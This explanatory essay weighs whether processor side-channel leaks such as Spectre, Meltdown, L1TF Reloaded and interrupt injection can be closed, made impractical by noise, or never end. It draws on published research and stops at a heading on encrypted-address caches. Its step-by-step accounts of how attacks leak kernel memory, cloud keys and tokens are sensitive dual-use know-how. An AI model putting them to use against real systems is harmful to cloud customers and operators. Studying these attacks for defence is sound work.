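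Outsiders can't prove anything about Intel's or AMD's chips because the designs are secret, but they can test them. *Revizor* (2021) presents a tool that searches for programs and pairs of inputs with equal contract traces, runs them on a real chip and checks whether an attacker could tell the inputs apart. If so, the chip violates the contract. On Intel processors, the tool found known attacks and new variants, with no false alarms. The known attacks included Spectre; MDS, in which discarded instructions pick up data from buffers inside the core; and LVI, in which an attacker plants a value for the victim's discarded instructions to use.

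Later versions found previously unknown leaks in both Intel and AMD processors, according to Reineke. Oleksenko and colleagues used the same approach to search for leaks across isolation boundaries. Such tests can find violations of a chip's contract, but can't prove that there are none.

### Provable safety and incomplete models

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply proof far beyond operating systems and chips. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define what must never happen in them. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that an action is safe before taking it. They call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, and they expect AI to make the proofs increasingly routine.

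Better automation would help with work such as repairing seL4's 685 broken proofs. A simple program can check a finished proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it. But the proof helps only if its theorem describes the real machine.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". It also reports a suspicion that nobody can prove anything significant about extremely complex systems. Significant proofs do exist for seL4, a small system designed with proof in mind, but nobody has done the same for a commercial processor.

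Side channels can also leak secrets despite a valid proof, even when no new physical effect is involved. Before Spectre, programmers commonly assumed that constant-time code was safe. Their reasoning could be flawless, but it relied on assumptions about hardware that processors with speculative execution didn't meet. The time-protection proof leaves out power use, heat and electromagnetic signals, so it would remain valid even if one of them revealed a secret.

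Models can also be wrong about how defences interact, so proving that each part is safe is not enough. *Supporting Secured Integration of Microarchitectural Defenses* (Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues, 2026) reports eight cases in which one defence broke an assumption that another relied on. In their simulator, a careless combination of published defences allowed a covert channel, while a repaired version resisted the attack.

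Supporters of contracts can reply that if testing a model reveals a leak, designers can remove the leak or add it to the contract, as the power-use proof for Ibex added a physical effect. Building a model can also reveal mistakes. Ge and colleagues had tried to put shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. While formalising this step, Buckley and colleagues discovered that ordinary reads can't guarantee such a state.

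Widening a contract makes it accurate again, but programs that followed the old one may need rewriting. The reply is therefore much stronger for leaks that designers find before a chip goes on sale.

The objection rules out a guarantee against every conceivable leak, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that specified leaks can be closed. Even a limited proof would make an attacker's job harder, because they would have to find an effect that the proof's model leaves out or hardware that doesn't match the model.

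### Sharing no hardware

The simplest way to stop programs from leaking information to each other through shared hardware is to give them separate hardware. Buckley and colleagues point out that giving each domain its own copy of all the state in a core would essentially mean copying the core. Programs on separate machines have no common cache, predictor or path to memory, so an attacker would have to use something else, such as the timing of network replies or the machine's power use.

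Anyone who can afford separate machines can therefore already prevent this whole class of leaks. Cloud providers make money by keeping shared machines busy, so they need to know whether a shared processor can offer similar protection at a competitive speed and price.

A competitive commercial processor would settle the matter in favour of the closability claim if its published contract covered speculation, was strict enough for ordinary software to rely on, and survived years of attack. No such processor exists yet. Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, but Reineke notes that these don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. He thinks commercial processors are probably too complex for even their designers to verify with current methods. Progress would require better algorithms or processors designed from the start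 to satisfy a contract. If attackers kept finding serious leaks that such a contract had left out, that would support the inexhaustibility claim instead.

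## The view that noise and cost set the limit

Until someone sells such a processor, people have to work on machines that leak. The cost claim is the view that they can do so in reasonable safety, because noise, access and effort limit what any attacker can learn from the leaks. Cloudflare built its Workers product on this view. Workers runs customers' JavaScript on servers close to their users and keeps thousands of customers in one process, an arrangement that Chrome gave up for websites after Spectre. Cloudflare conceded that it could not run a separate process for every customer, but said that its many defences could make a Spectre attack too costly to be feasible.

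Noise is the strongest part of the case for this view. A rich or skilled attacker may get around limits on access and effort, but no amount of analysis can recover information that noise has destroyed.

### How much a leak can carry

Let X be the secret and Y everything the attacker measures. The entropy H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits. For a random 256-bit key it is 256. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the measurements. Mutual information is the difference:

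I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

An attacker who starts with 256 bits of uncertainty and ends with 200 has learned 56 bits.

Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. The simplest noisy example is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with probability p, independently of the others. If it carries r bits per second, its capacity is

C = r(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

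With no errors, the capacity equals the raw rate r. If the channel flips 20% of the bits, the capacity falls to 28% of r. If it flips half of them, the capacity is zero, because the attacker could do as well by guessing.

This limit applies to every attacker who uses the channel, however intelligent, because all their conclusions come from Y. Better statistics can extract more of the information in Y but can't add any. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender who encodes the message suitably can get as close to capacity as they like, with almost no errors. The victim of a side channel doesn't encode anything for the attacker's benefit, so the attacker usually has to repeat measurements and gets less than the capacity.

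Weak signals take many measurements to use. If each measurement is right 51% of the time, it provides about 0.0003 bits, so learning one bit takes about 3,500 measurements even with optimal statistical analysis. At 50.5%, which is half the advantage over guessing, it takes four times as many. The same square law is why random delays greatly increased the number of measurements needed for Kocher's timing attack.

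Defenders can also limit how long a secret stays useful. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) presents a Spectre attack on Workers. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack leaked 120 bits per hour. At that rate, a customer who replaced a 256-bit key every hour would lose at most 120 bits of each key, leaving at least 136 bits, far too many for the attacker to guess.

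### Twenty-five years or six seconds

A slow leak can still do serious damage if the attacker knows which address to read. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that interrupt injection, an attack by Trujillo and Yan of MIT, read a Linux kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. At that rate, copying 4 GiB of memory would take about 25 years, but reading a 32-byte key at a known address would take about 6 seconds.

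Allowing for errors doesn't change the result much. If 91.97% is the share of bits that are right, then r is 43.8 bits per second, p is 0.08 and the capacity is about 26 bits per second, so reading the key takes at least 10 seconds. In practice, one reading would leave about 21 wrong bits. Reading the key seven times and taking a majority vote on each bit would take 41 seconds and, if the errors are independent, leave an average of 0.3 wrong bits.

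Capacity therefore doesn't measure harm. The channel is the same in both cases, but knowing the address cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 134 million. Capacity also counts all bits equally, although a 32-byte key can be worth more to an attacker than the rest of the machine's memory.

### What published bit rates are worth

Calculating a channel's capacity requires a speed and an error rate measured under the same conditions, and research papers often don't report both. Fayolle and colleagues checked 83 attack papers for 19 kinds of benchmarking flaw. They found an average of 5.72 flaws per paper, counting partial ones, and 77 of the papers had at least one full flaw.

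| Flaw | Papers it could apply to | Full flaw | Partial flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error rate | 82 | 11 | 9 |
| No test of resistance to noise | 81 | 30 | 21 |
| Unfair comparison with other attacks | 52 | 35 | 2 |
| Tests only in highly controlled or simplified conditions | 83 | 14 | 0 |
| No code or materials to reproduce the attack | 83 | 41 | 20 |

Even when papers report error rates, they may be calculated differently. Suppose a receiver misses the first bit of a long random message, so that every later bit moves up one place. Comparing the messages position by position will show about half the bits as wrong, while counting the insertions, deletions and flips needed to repair the message will give a single error. The 91.97% figure for interrupt injection is similarly ambiguous. If it is the share of correct bytes instead of correct bits, and all wrong values are equally likely, the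 capacity is 38 bits per second instead of 26.

Many of the published speeds are also for covert channels, in which the sender cooperates. A victim doesn't repeat bits on request or synchronize with the attacker. The review's percentages don't cover speculative attacks like interrupt injection, though the same questions are worth asking about those.

Some of these flaws make attacks look stronger than they would be on a busy server, which supports the cost claim. But a bit rate from an experiment is what one program achieved on one machine, so it is only a lower limit on how fast the leak can reveal data. The cost claim needs an upper limit, and the formula gives one only if r and p describe the best measurement anyone could make.

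### Noise in real clouds

Zhao and colleagues measured how much noisier a real cloud is than a laboratory. On Google Cloud Run, background programs accessed each set of the shared cache 11.5 times per millisecond on average, compared with 0.29 on a quiet machine. To watch a cache set, an attacker must first find a group of addresses that fills it. Existing methods did this at least 97% of the time in the laboratory but only 3% to 56% of the time in the cloud, and running them between 3 and 5 a.m. barely helped.

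The methods failed largely because they were slow, though their failure also fits the view that noise and cost set the limit. One kind of test took 4.6 milliseconds, and other programs would use the cache set about 53 times in that period. A version that made its memory reads in parallel took 0.13 milliseconds and had an 18% chance of finishing undisturbed. Zhao and colleagues then found a quick way to discard about 15 of every 16 candidate addresses before testing, and a faster way to search the rest. Their median success rate rose to 99.1%, even though other programs were as active as before, because those programs had less time to interfere with each test.

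In that experiment the noise came from real customers, but the victim was the researchers' own program. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues attacked a harder target, a virtual machine whose software they treated as unknown. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, became public in August 2025. It uses L1TF, a 2018 flaw in older Intel processors that lets a virtual machine speculatively read whatever is in its core's innermost data cache. Cloud providers try to keep other customers' data out of that cache. The attacker gets around this with a request that causes the hypervisor to load the data speculatively, while a second thread on the same core reads it.

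On Google's cloud the leak ran at about one byte per second, and roughly half the bytes were wrong. Google confirmed that a defence it has not made public caused the low accuracy. The machine had about 825 GB of memory, so reading all of it would have taken more than 26,000 years. Hertogh and colleagues instead followed pointers, the addresses that the hypervisor and operating system store to find their data. Every few steps they checked for mistakes, for example by testing whether the next entry in a list pointed back to the previous one, and went back if they found one. The final target was a web server's private key, which consists of two prime numbers, so they could detect a wrong byte by testing whether each number was prime.

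The attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, and those took 14.2 hours on average:

| Step | Average time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find a starting address in the hypervisor's memory | 10.9 hours | 76.3% |
| Find the victim's virtual machine | 2.6 hours | 18.3% |
| Find the web server inside it | 0.3 hours | 2.2% |
| Read the key | 0.4 hours | 3.2% |

To avoid exposing other customers, the researchers rented whole machines and ran the victim themselves. They simulated other customers' activity with programs that put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network. Under these loads, the attack succeeded in all ten runs, taking 15.2 hours on average.

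On Amazon's cloud, the same leak was more accurate than on Google's, at about 95%, but the attackers got nothing from other virtual machines because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. The leak on Google's cloud did more harm even though it was noisier. Google has since deployed a similar kind of separation on the affected processors.

### The theft of a token from Cloudflare Workers

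Cloudflare relied on several measures to keep Spectre attacks slow. The clock available to a script did not advance while the script was computing. Scripts could not run several threads or share memory, and each could use at most 30 seconds of processor time. A detector moved scripts that showed signs of a Spectre attack into separate processes.

Schwarzl and colleagues, two of whom work at Cloudflare, got past all of these. They made a clock by opening a network connection to another program, which recorded the time before and after each measurement. Their best timer ran in Cloudflare's container service on the same machine, but a server about 1,200 kilometres away also worked. Each message to a certain type of long-lived script reset the time limit, so regular messages kept the attack going for anywhere from 5 to more than 20 hours.

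A network timer is far too coarse to detect a single cache miss, so the researchers amplified the signal with a pattern of reads. The reads cause a long series of cache misses if the leaked bit has put one extra line in the cache, and a series of hits if it hasn't. The time difference reached about 400 microseconds before some interruption disturbed the cache, so they repeated the whole process in an outer loop to make the total difference as large as they needed. The 2021 attack had relied on repetition alone, with 250,000 rounds for each bit.

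The detector missed the attack for two reasons. It isolated a script only after the script had finished, and this one kept running. It also compared mispredicted branches with a measure of how much code the script used, and the constant network traffic raised that measure enough to make the script look normal.

The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times as fast as in 2021. It stole a token, a credential used to prove a program's identity, which the researchers had planted in their own victim script. They also fixed the attack and victim scripts to the same machine and worked at night, when its processors were 10% to 25% busy. Higher loads slowed the attack but did not stop it.

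The attackers built a channel with a higher capacity, so the faster rate is still within Shannon's limit. At 12 bits per second, the 256-bit key that was safe for an hour at the old rate would take about 21 seconds to read. This result contradicts the *security model* in Cloudflare's developer documentation, which describes Workers as "resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks".

*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, reports that Cloudflare improved its detector and adopted a V8 feature that removes many of the full-length pointers the attack used. In September 2025 the company also began using memory protection keys, which make the processor refuse access to memory that carries a different key. About 12 keys are available, so with random assignment 11 of every 12 reads of another customer's memory would fail. Cloudflare also ensures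 that neighbouring regions never share a key. Schwarzl and Pedersen warn that neither the V8 feature nor the keys are a complete answer to Spectre. When its defences meant to make attacks impractical failed, the company responded partly by adding a hardware boundary, as supporters of the closability claim would recommend.

### Use by criminals and states

There is a lack of public evidence that criminals or states use such attacks in the cloud. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no signs of active exploitation at Cloudflare over three years. Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of realistic speculative execution attacks on commercial clouds.

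The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place if attacks are rarely noticed. If monitoring catches a share d of attacks and never raises a false alarm, the lack of a report multiplies the odds that an attack took place by 1 − d. When d is 90%, the odds fall to a tenth, but when it is 5%, they hardly change. For L1TF Reloaded, d seems to be very low. Hertogh and colleagues ran their experiments for several months, and Amazon and Google told them that no monitoring system had detected the attack, even though Google has monitored for certain L1TF attacks since 2018.

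Other traces might expose a thief. The timing traffic in the Workers attack had recognisable patterns, and criminals usually have to use a stolen key to profit from it. If they did this on a large scale, investigators would probably find thefts they couldn't explain. A state that stole a few keys and used them sparingly could escape notice for years. The lack of reported attacks is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread crime, but only weak evidence against occasional espionage.

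It also doesn't show that the attacks are impractical. Criminals may just find it easier to trick someone into revealing a password. In that case, side channels would become more attractive if other routes closed or if the expert work became easier. Hertogh and colleagues had to work out by hand how the hypervisors arranged their data. A far more capable attacker could avoid that work but would still face the noise.

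### A test on production systems

To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how often complete attacks succeed on production systems with unknown neighbours. None of the three cloud demonstrations measured this for a victim the attackers had to find among other customers' programs. In a proper test, volunteers would place secrets in ordinary rented services without telling the attackers which machines they were on. The attackers would start with a normal customer account and count every failure, including failures to reach the right machine. They would report the share of secrets recovered and the time and money spent. The provider would have to agree, and the attackers would need a way to search for the volunteers' data without reading anyone else's.

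The cost claim would be well supported for the systems tested if several strong teams recovered almost nothing and later teams did no better with new methods. A high success rate for a few days' rent would refute the claim for those systems. A low success rate in a single round would be much weaker evidence for it, since the 2021 measurements of Workers had also looked reassuring.

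## Whether repairs to speculative execution converge

Researchers have been attacking speculative execution, and vendors repairing it, since January 2018, which gives a long record for testing the three views. If the repairs converge, each round should leave fewer leaks, until attackers run out of causes to exploit. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) predicts the opposite, that layers of repairs will slow down generations of hardware and leave them "still vulnerable to both known and future variants". "Transient execution" refers to instructions that a processor starts and then discards.

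The record looks different for Meltdown and for Spectre, since one is much easier to repair than the other.

### How a discarded read leaves a secret behind

Spectre variant 1 is the attack on bounds checks that Chrome's engineers faced. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) gives the standard example. A program checks that x is less than the length of array1, reads y = array1[x], and then reads array2[y × 4096]. Suppose array1 has 16 entries, and the byte 5,000 places from its start is part of a secret and equals 83.

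1. After training the processor with valid positions, the attacker flushes array2 and the length of array1 from the cache, then supplies x = 5000. The length takes a long time to arrive, so the processor goes ahead and reads the 83.
2. The processor multiplies 83 by 4,096 and loads array2[339,968] into the cache, where the line stays after the check fails.
3. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 places in array2 that a byte could have selected. Only the one for 83 is fast.

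The factor of 4,096 puts each possible value on its own page of memory, so a prefetcher is unlikely to load a neighbouring value's cache line and make it unclear which value was read.

Variant 2 exploits indirect branches, jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from a table of earlier ones, the branch target buffer. In the original attack, a malicious program could plant an entry there that the kernel's branch would use. The kernel would then briefly jump to a gadget, a piece of its own code that happens to read a secret and load a cache line that depends on it. The attacker could choose a gadget from anywhere in the kernel's code, unlike in variant 1, which works only where the victim already runs suitable code after a check.

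In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program reads a kernel address it has no permission to read, so the attack doesn't rely on the victim's code. *PerSpectron* (2026) explains that affected processors checked permissions late and raised an error only when an instruction became final. Before that, the next instruction could use the forbidden byte to pick a line of the attacker's array. The program then recovered from the error and timed accesses to the array, as in step 3.

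In Meltdown, the hardware gives a running program data it isn't allowed to read. Designers can fix this by withholding the data whenever the permission check fails, and they lose little speed because legitimate programs don't depend on forbidden reads. In Spectre, the victim reads data it is allowed to read, but does so after a wrong branch prediction, when it shouldn't. To rule this out, designers would have to stop predicting branches or hide every trace of a wrong prediction.

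### Meltdown's successors

Operating systems first dealt with Meltdown by removing most of the kernel from the page tables that are active while ordinary programs run. Later processors closed the original leak by withholding the data, but other parts of the chip had the same flaw.

Foreshadow, also called L1TF, followed in August 2018. When a page table marked a page as absent, Intel's processors still used the address left in the entry to read from the innermost cache. Fallout, RIDL and ZombieLoad, the MDS attacks, appeared in 2019 and targeted buffers inside the core. According to the encyclopedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability*, they exposed, among other things, recently written data and the contents of the line-fill buffers and load ports, including data from other processes and virtual machines. The article also says that repairs built into Intel's Coffee Lake chips after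 the 2018 attacks made them even more vulnerable than older chips. Downfall, in 2023, exploited an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory and could leak old register contents from another program.

AMD's processors were not vulnerable to Meltdown itself, but in July 2025 the company disclosed transient scheduler attacks, which it had identified while investigating the findings of Oleksenko and colleagues. The processor sometimes treats a read as complete before valid data has arrived. Later instructions briefly run on the invalid data, and their timing can reveal something about that data.

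In all these cases, a read can't finish normally and the processor passes on whatever data is available. The leaks therefore share one cause, which appears in different parts of the chip. Intel's later designs fixed Foreshadow, the buffer leaks and Downfall in silicon by no longer passing on the data. Attackers also lost some control over what they could read. Meltdown let them choose any address the kernel had mapped, Foreshadow limited them to data in the innermost cache, and the buffer attacks exposed only whatever was passing through. This looks like convergence, although it has taken more than seven years, and on Coffee Lake a repair made a neighbouring leak worse.

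### Bounds checks, one at a time

Chipmakers have largely left programmers to defend against Spectre variant 1. Protecting every check slows programs down, as Chrome's engineers found. According to *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, most tools and reviewers therefore look for specific patterns of dangerous code and protect only the code that matches.

The paper examines a danger that a template for array checks can miss. A program may use the same register for an address on one path and for a number supplied by the user on another. If the processor takes the wrong path, it treats the user's number as an address and reads from it, even though the code uses no array.

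Variant 1 has had the same cause since 2018, but new code can always contain new gadgets, so the search for them has no natural end. Gadgets that look harmless can also become useful to attackers when combined with another flaw, as Hertogh and colleagues showed on Google's cloud by pairing one with Foreshadow.

### Two lines of repair for indirect branches

Variant 2 has the longest series of repairs and bypasses. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan) traces the series from 2018 to 2025. Some repairs steer the kernel away from poisoned predictions, and others keep each program's predictions separate.

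Retpoline belongs to the first group. It replaces an indirect jump with a return, the instruction that ends a function and goes back to its caller. Processors predict returns from a separate structure, the return stack buffer, and retpoline puts a harmless destination there first. Retbleed (2022) showed that attackers could still misdirect these predictions. Intel chips used other predictions when the return stack buffer was empty, and on AMD chips, a poisoned entry in the branch target buffer could override the return stack buffer.

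AMD responded by routing every return in the kernel through one protected location. Inception (2023) defeated that defense using an effect called Phantom. A processor predicts where the next branch is before it decodes the instructions, so it can predict a branch where none exists. An attacker can make it predict nonexistent function calls, which fill the return stack with a destination the attacker chose. AMD then introduced saferet, which puts a safe destination on the return stack immediately before each return.

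The second group began with processors that keep user and kernel predictions apart. Branch History Injection (2022) got around this because the predictor also uses a history of recent branches, which still carried over from user to kernel. An attacker could arrange that history to make one kernel branch use another's destination. InSpectre Gadget (2024) showed that the attack is feasible even when ordinary users cannot load their own small programs into the kernel, contrary to what people first thought. Intel now recommends clearing the history on entry to the kernel, and its newer chips isolate it in hardware.

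Three more bypasses followed in 2025:

- *Branch Privilege Injection* found a race condition in all recent Intel processors. The predictor learns the outcome of a branch slightly late. If the processor has switched to the kernel in the meantime, it can label the user's prediction as the kernel's own. Variants of the race also crossed from virtual machine to hypervisor and got past the barrier instruction that is meant to flush old predictions.
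- Training Solo did without training from user code. It made the kernel's own branches train each other, so that even perfect separation between user and kernel would not have helped. The work also exposed two Intel hardware flaws. One affects only indirect branches in the lower half of a cache line, and VUSec's *Training Solo* reports that Intel and Linux engineers dealt with it by moving all such branches to the upper half. (VUSec is a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.)
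- VMScape attacked from inside a virtual machine. Existing defences protected the hypervisor's kernel but not QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that imitates the virtual machine's devices. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, a virtual machine could read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4. The flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, as well as Intel's Coffee Lake.

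Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that the barrier instruction left some return predictions in place on two recent Intel cores. The fault was in the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor that carries out complicated instructions. Wikner exploited it in an attack from one process on another.

### Interrupt injection

These repairs clean or isolate the predictor before the kernel uses it. Trujillo and Yan realised that an attacker could poison it again in between. They call this gap TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use", and they call their method of exploiting it interrupt injection.

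An interrupt makes the processor put its current work aside to deal with an event, such as a key press or an expired timer. Linux lets ordinary programs schedule timers to the nanosecond. On an AMD Zen 2 machine, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker uses Inception to plant false predictions in the code that handles interrupts.
2. The attacker sets a timer and calls the kernel.
3. The kernel is about to execute a return, so saferet puts a safe destination on the return stack.
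4. The timer goes off before the return runs. The processor handles the interrupt, and the planted predictions put the attacker's destination on the return stack.
5. The kernel resumes, and its return briefly jumps to the attacker's gadget.

The gap in step 4 is only two instructions long. The attacker made it last longer by using a second thread on the same core to push saferet's code out of the cache, so the processor had to wait for it. With a suitable system call, about 2% of the time an interrupt landed in the gap while the attacker controlled the necessary registers.

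Trujillo and Yan tested four processor generations with all the default defences switched on:

| Processor | Defence | Tries that caused a misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software clears the branch history | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware isolates the branch history | 0.22% |
| AMD Zen 2 | saferet | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | saferet | 0% |

The zero for Zen 4 is weak evidence of safety, because Inception poisons only part of the return stack there, and mispredictions appeared when the researchers added extra returns to the gap. Arrow Lake's result is strange because Raptor Lake, an older Intel chip, has a defence of the same name and produced no mispredictions. Trujillo and Yan suspect that Intel implemented the defence differently in the two generations.

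On the Intel chips, the researchers added the vulnerable branches and the gadget to the kernel themselves, and lengthened the gap by making the kernel write 8,192 bytes. This proves that the defences can fail, but it does not demonstrate the theft of a secret.

The Zen 2 attack worked end to end on an ordinary Linux kernel. It first located the kernel in memory, which succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of 548 seconds. It could then read memory at the 5.47 bytes per second and 91.97% accuracy mentioned earlier. That was too slow to search 16 gigabytes for the password file, so the attacker filled over 10 gigabytes with marked pages that could be skipped, and tested whether each remaining page began with "root", the first word of the file. This found the file in five of ten attempts, with an average running time of 18 minutes. The file contains only a hash of the administrator's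 password, so the attacker would still have to guess the password that produced it.

The vendors disagreed about what to do. AMD released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Intel paid the researchers a bonus but told them that practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Intel's August 2026 announcement, *TONTOU*, groups the behaviour with Branch History Injection and other known attacks. It says that Intel has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and plans no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan reply that the existing guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the attack. Arm told them that it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

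Intel is right that nobody has shown a complete attack on its chips. But experts also thought Branch History Injection was infeasible without help from inside the kernel, and that belief lasted only two years. Intel's problem is also harder to fix than AMD's. AMD can clean the return stack a second time when the interrupt ends, but resetting Intel's branch history to a fixed value could make the attack more reliable, because the attack only needs the history to be the same after each interrupt. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help, and Trujillo and Yan suggest running it just before the kernel resumes.

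### Branch Target Reuse

VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) attacks programs that generate machine code while they run, as browsers do with JavaScript. These programs delete old code and put new code in the same memory. The processor ends up running the new instructions, but it may keep the predictions it made for the old ones.

The complete attack on Linux uses classic BPF, a small language in which ordinary users can write filters for the kernel to run. The attacker installs a filter and runs it, so the processor records where its code starts. The attacker then removes it and installs a second filter that overlaps the same memory. When the kernel runs the second filter, the processor briefly jumps to the old starting point, which now lies in the middle of an instruction. Instructions on x86 vary in length, so the same bytes form different instructions when execution starts at a different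 point. The processor then runs a gadget that the attacker has hidden in the second filter's constants.

VUSec reports that the exploit leaks 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives "expected" rates of 5.7 and 5.4 kilobytes per second for two Intel cores, about 700 times as much. VUSec's figure is better because VUSec built the exploit and the figure describes the whole attack. It also fits the time needed to steal the administrator's password hash, which IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* puts at three minutes on one core and five on the other. Three minutes at 8 bytes per second yields at most 1,440 bytes, but that can be enough for an attacker who follows the kernel's pointers to the right page.

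The attacks on the other targets were less successful. In Firefox, VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full attack. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, the processor could jump past the instruction that keeps untrusted code inside its sandbox, but GraalVM's housekeeping wiped the predictions before the attacker could use them. Linuxiac notes that the underlying behaviour appeared on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though the complete exploit works only on Intel.

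Hardware vendors answered that software should use the existing way to flush old predictions. Linux now flushes the predictor before it reuses memory for new filters, according to a notice published by Rapid7. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM puts its code, while Mozilla decided to focus on separating websites into different processes, as Chrome had done. It is a good sign that engineers could close a new attack with an old tool, but the Linux repair depends on the same barrier instruction that Wikner found leaving predictions behind.

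### Old causes in new RISC-V chips

*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested all the RISC-V processors on sale that execute instructions out of order, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920, and found all three vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. Many people had assumed that commercial RISC-V processors were too simple to be vulnerable. The paper also reports the first attack to read arbitrary kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware. ThreatCluster's *RISC-V Processors Found Vulnerable to Spectre Attacks* gives the speed as 338 bytes per second.

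SiFive had announced just after Spectre became public that its processor designs were not affected. This may well have been correct at the time, since the P550 came out years later, but such an assurance can quickly go out of date when a company moves to faster designs.

Compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V still mostly lack defences. The instruction set has no instruction for stopping speculation, so researchers had to test which existing instructions happen to stop it. They also found gadgets in the Linux kernel and submitted patches, several of which the kernel's developers have accepted.

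The RISC-V designers reproduced a problem that had been public for years, so even if repairs converge at Intel or AMD, that doesn't mean they will at other manufacturers. The RISC-V attack was about 60 times as fast as interrupt injection on Zen 2. This is consistent with eight years of repairs having made x86 harder to attack, although a comparison between such different machines can't prove it.

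### New causes or unfinished repairs

To judge whether processor flaws are as endless as the long list of named attacks makes them look, it helps to ask which attacks the existing repairs would have stopped if they had been complete. The main repair for variant 2 is separation, meaning that a prediction one program creates should never affect another program or the kernel.

| Attack | What went wrong | Would complete separation have stopped it? |
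|---|---|---|
| Retbleed (2022) | Returns used poisoned predictions from another table | Yes |
| Branch History Injection (2022) | Branch history crossed into the kernel | Yes |
| Inception (2023) | User code planted imaginary branches in the kernel | Yes |
| Faulty barrier (2024) | Microcode left some predictions in place | Yes |
| Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Predictions got the wrong privilege label | Yes |
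| VMScape (2025) | A program on the host shared predictions with a virtual machine | Yes |
| Training Solo (2025) | Kernel branches trained each other | No |
| Interrupt injection on AMD (2026) | Inception worked again after the cleaning | Yes |
| Interrupt injection on Intel (2026) | Kernel branches trained each other | No |
| Branch Target Reuse (2026) | Deleted code trained a branch that now leads to new code | No |

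Seven of the ten are cases where the same repair was left incomplete. The other three all arise because the attacker can get the victim to mistrain itself. This was not entirely new in 2025, because Branch History Injection had already warned about attacks within a single privilege level.

The number of causes depends on how broadly they are described. A broad enough description leaves only one ("the processor acts on predictions it hasn't checked"), and narrow ones could produce ten. Dividing them into two is useful because it helps designers choose a repair. Better separation would deal with the first cause but not the second, since the kernel needs its own predictions to run fast.

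A designer can, however, remove the prediction. Newer AMD processors no longer predict indirect jumps and calls in the kernel, so Trujillo and Yan had only returns to test there. The repairs for Meltdown similarly stopped the processor from passing on data it shouldn't. So far, repairs that remove an unsafe behaviour have held up much better than repairs that keep it and try to limit its effects. This supports the claim that these flaws can be closed, as long as manufacturers are willing to accept slower processors.

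At least for branch prediction, the record supports the claim that the flaws are inexhaustible less strongly than one would expect from the number of attacks. The claim has more support for entirely new features. Apple's load predictors, which made SLAP and FLOP possible, introduced causes that no repair to branch prediction would have fixed.

Several processor generations without a new root cause would show that repairs converge, provided that researchers kept searching as hard as they do now. They would need to list the known causes in advance, so that nobody could broaden the list later to cover a new attack. They would also need to test every generation afresh, because Arrow Lake was vulnerable where Raptor Lake was not, and to include features unrelated to branches. Any leak with a cause outside the list would restart the count of generations. By that standard, the count last restarted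 in 2025, with the attacks on Apple's load predictors and arguably with Training Solo, so even on the most optimistic reading there is less than two years of evidence for convergence.

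## Whether caches can be made free of leaks

Most speculative attacks end with a line left in the cache, which the attacker finds by timing a read. A cache that leaked nothing across isolation boundaries would stop many of these attacks from crossing them, and would also stop attacks such as Prime+Probe that don't need speculation. Designers have tried randomising the cache to hide which addresses compete for the same space, and partitioning it to give each program its own space.

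### Eviction sets

An attacker using Prime+Probe to watch a particular address needs an eviction set, a group of their own addresses that map to the same cache set as the victim's address and can push it out. If each cache set has 16 places, called ways, the eviction set needs 16 addresses.

*New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache* (Qureshi, 2019) describes how attackers find addresses that conflict in the same cache set. The attacker loads L random addresses, enough to make some set overflow, then leaves out one address and tests whether the rest still cause an overflow. If they do, the attacker drops the irrelevant address. Each test reads nearly the whole list, so the search takes about L² reads. Qureshi's faster method leaves out a group of addresses in each test. In his example with 28 addresses, three of which conflict, seven tests cut the list to 12 addresses, compared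 with 22 when removing one at a time. For a 16-way cache, the faster method takes about 37L reads.

A cache can change how it maps addresses to sets. An eviction set stops working once its addresses move to different sets, so the attacker has to find and use it before then.

### CEASER

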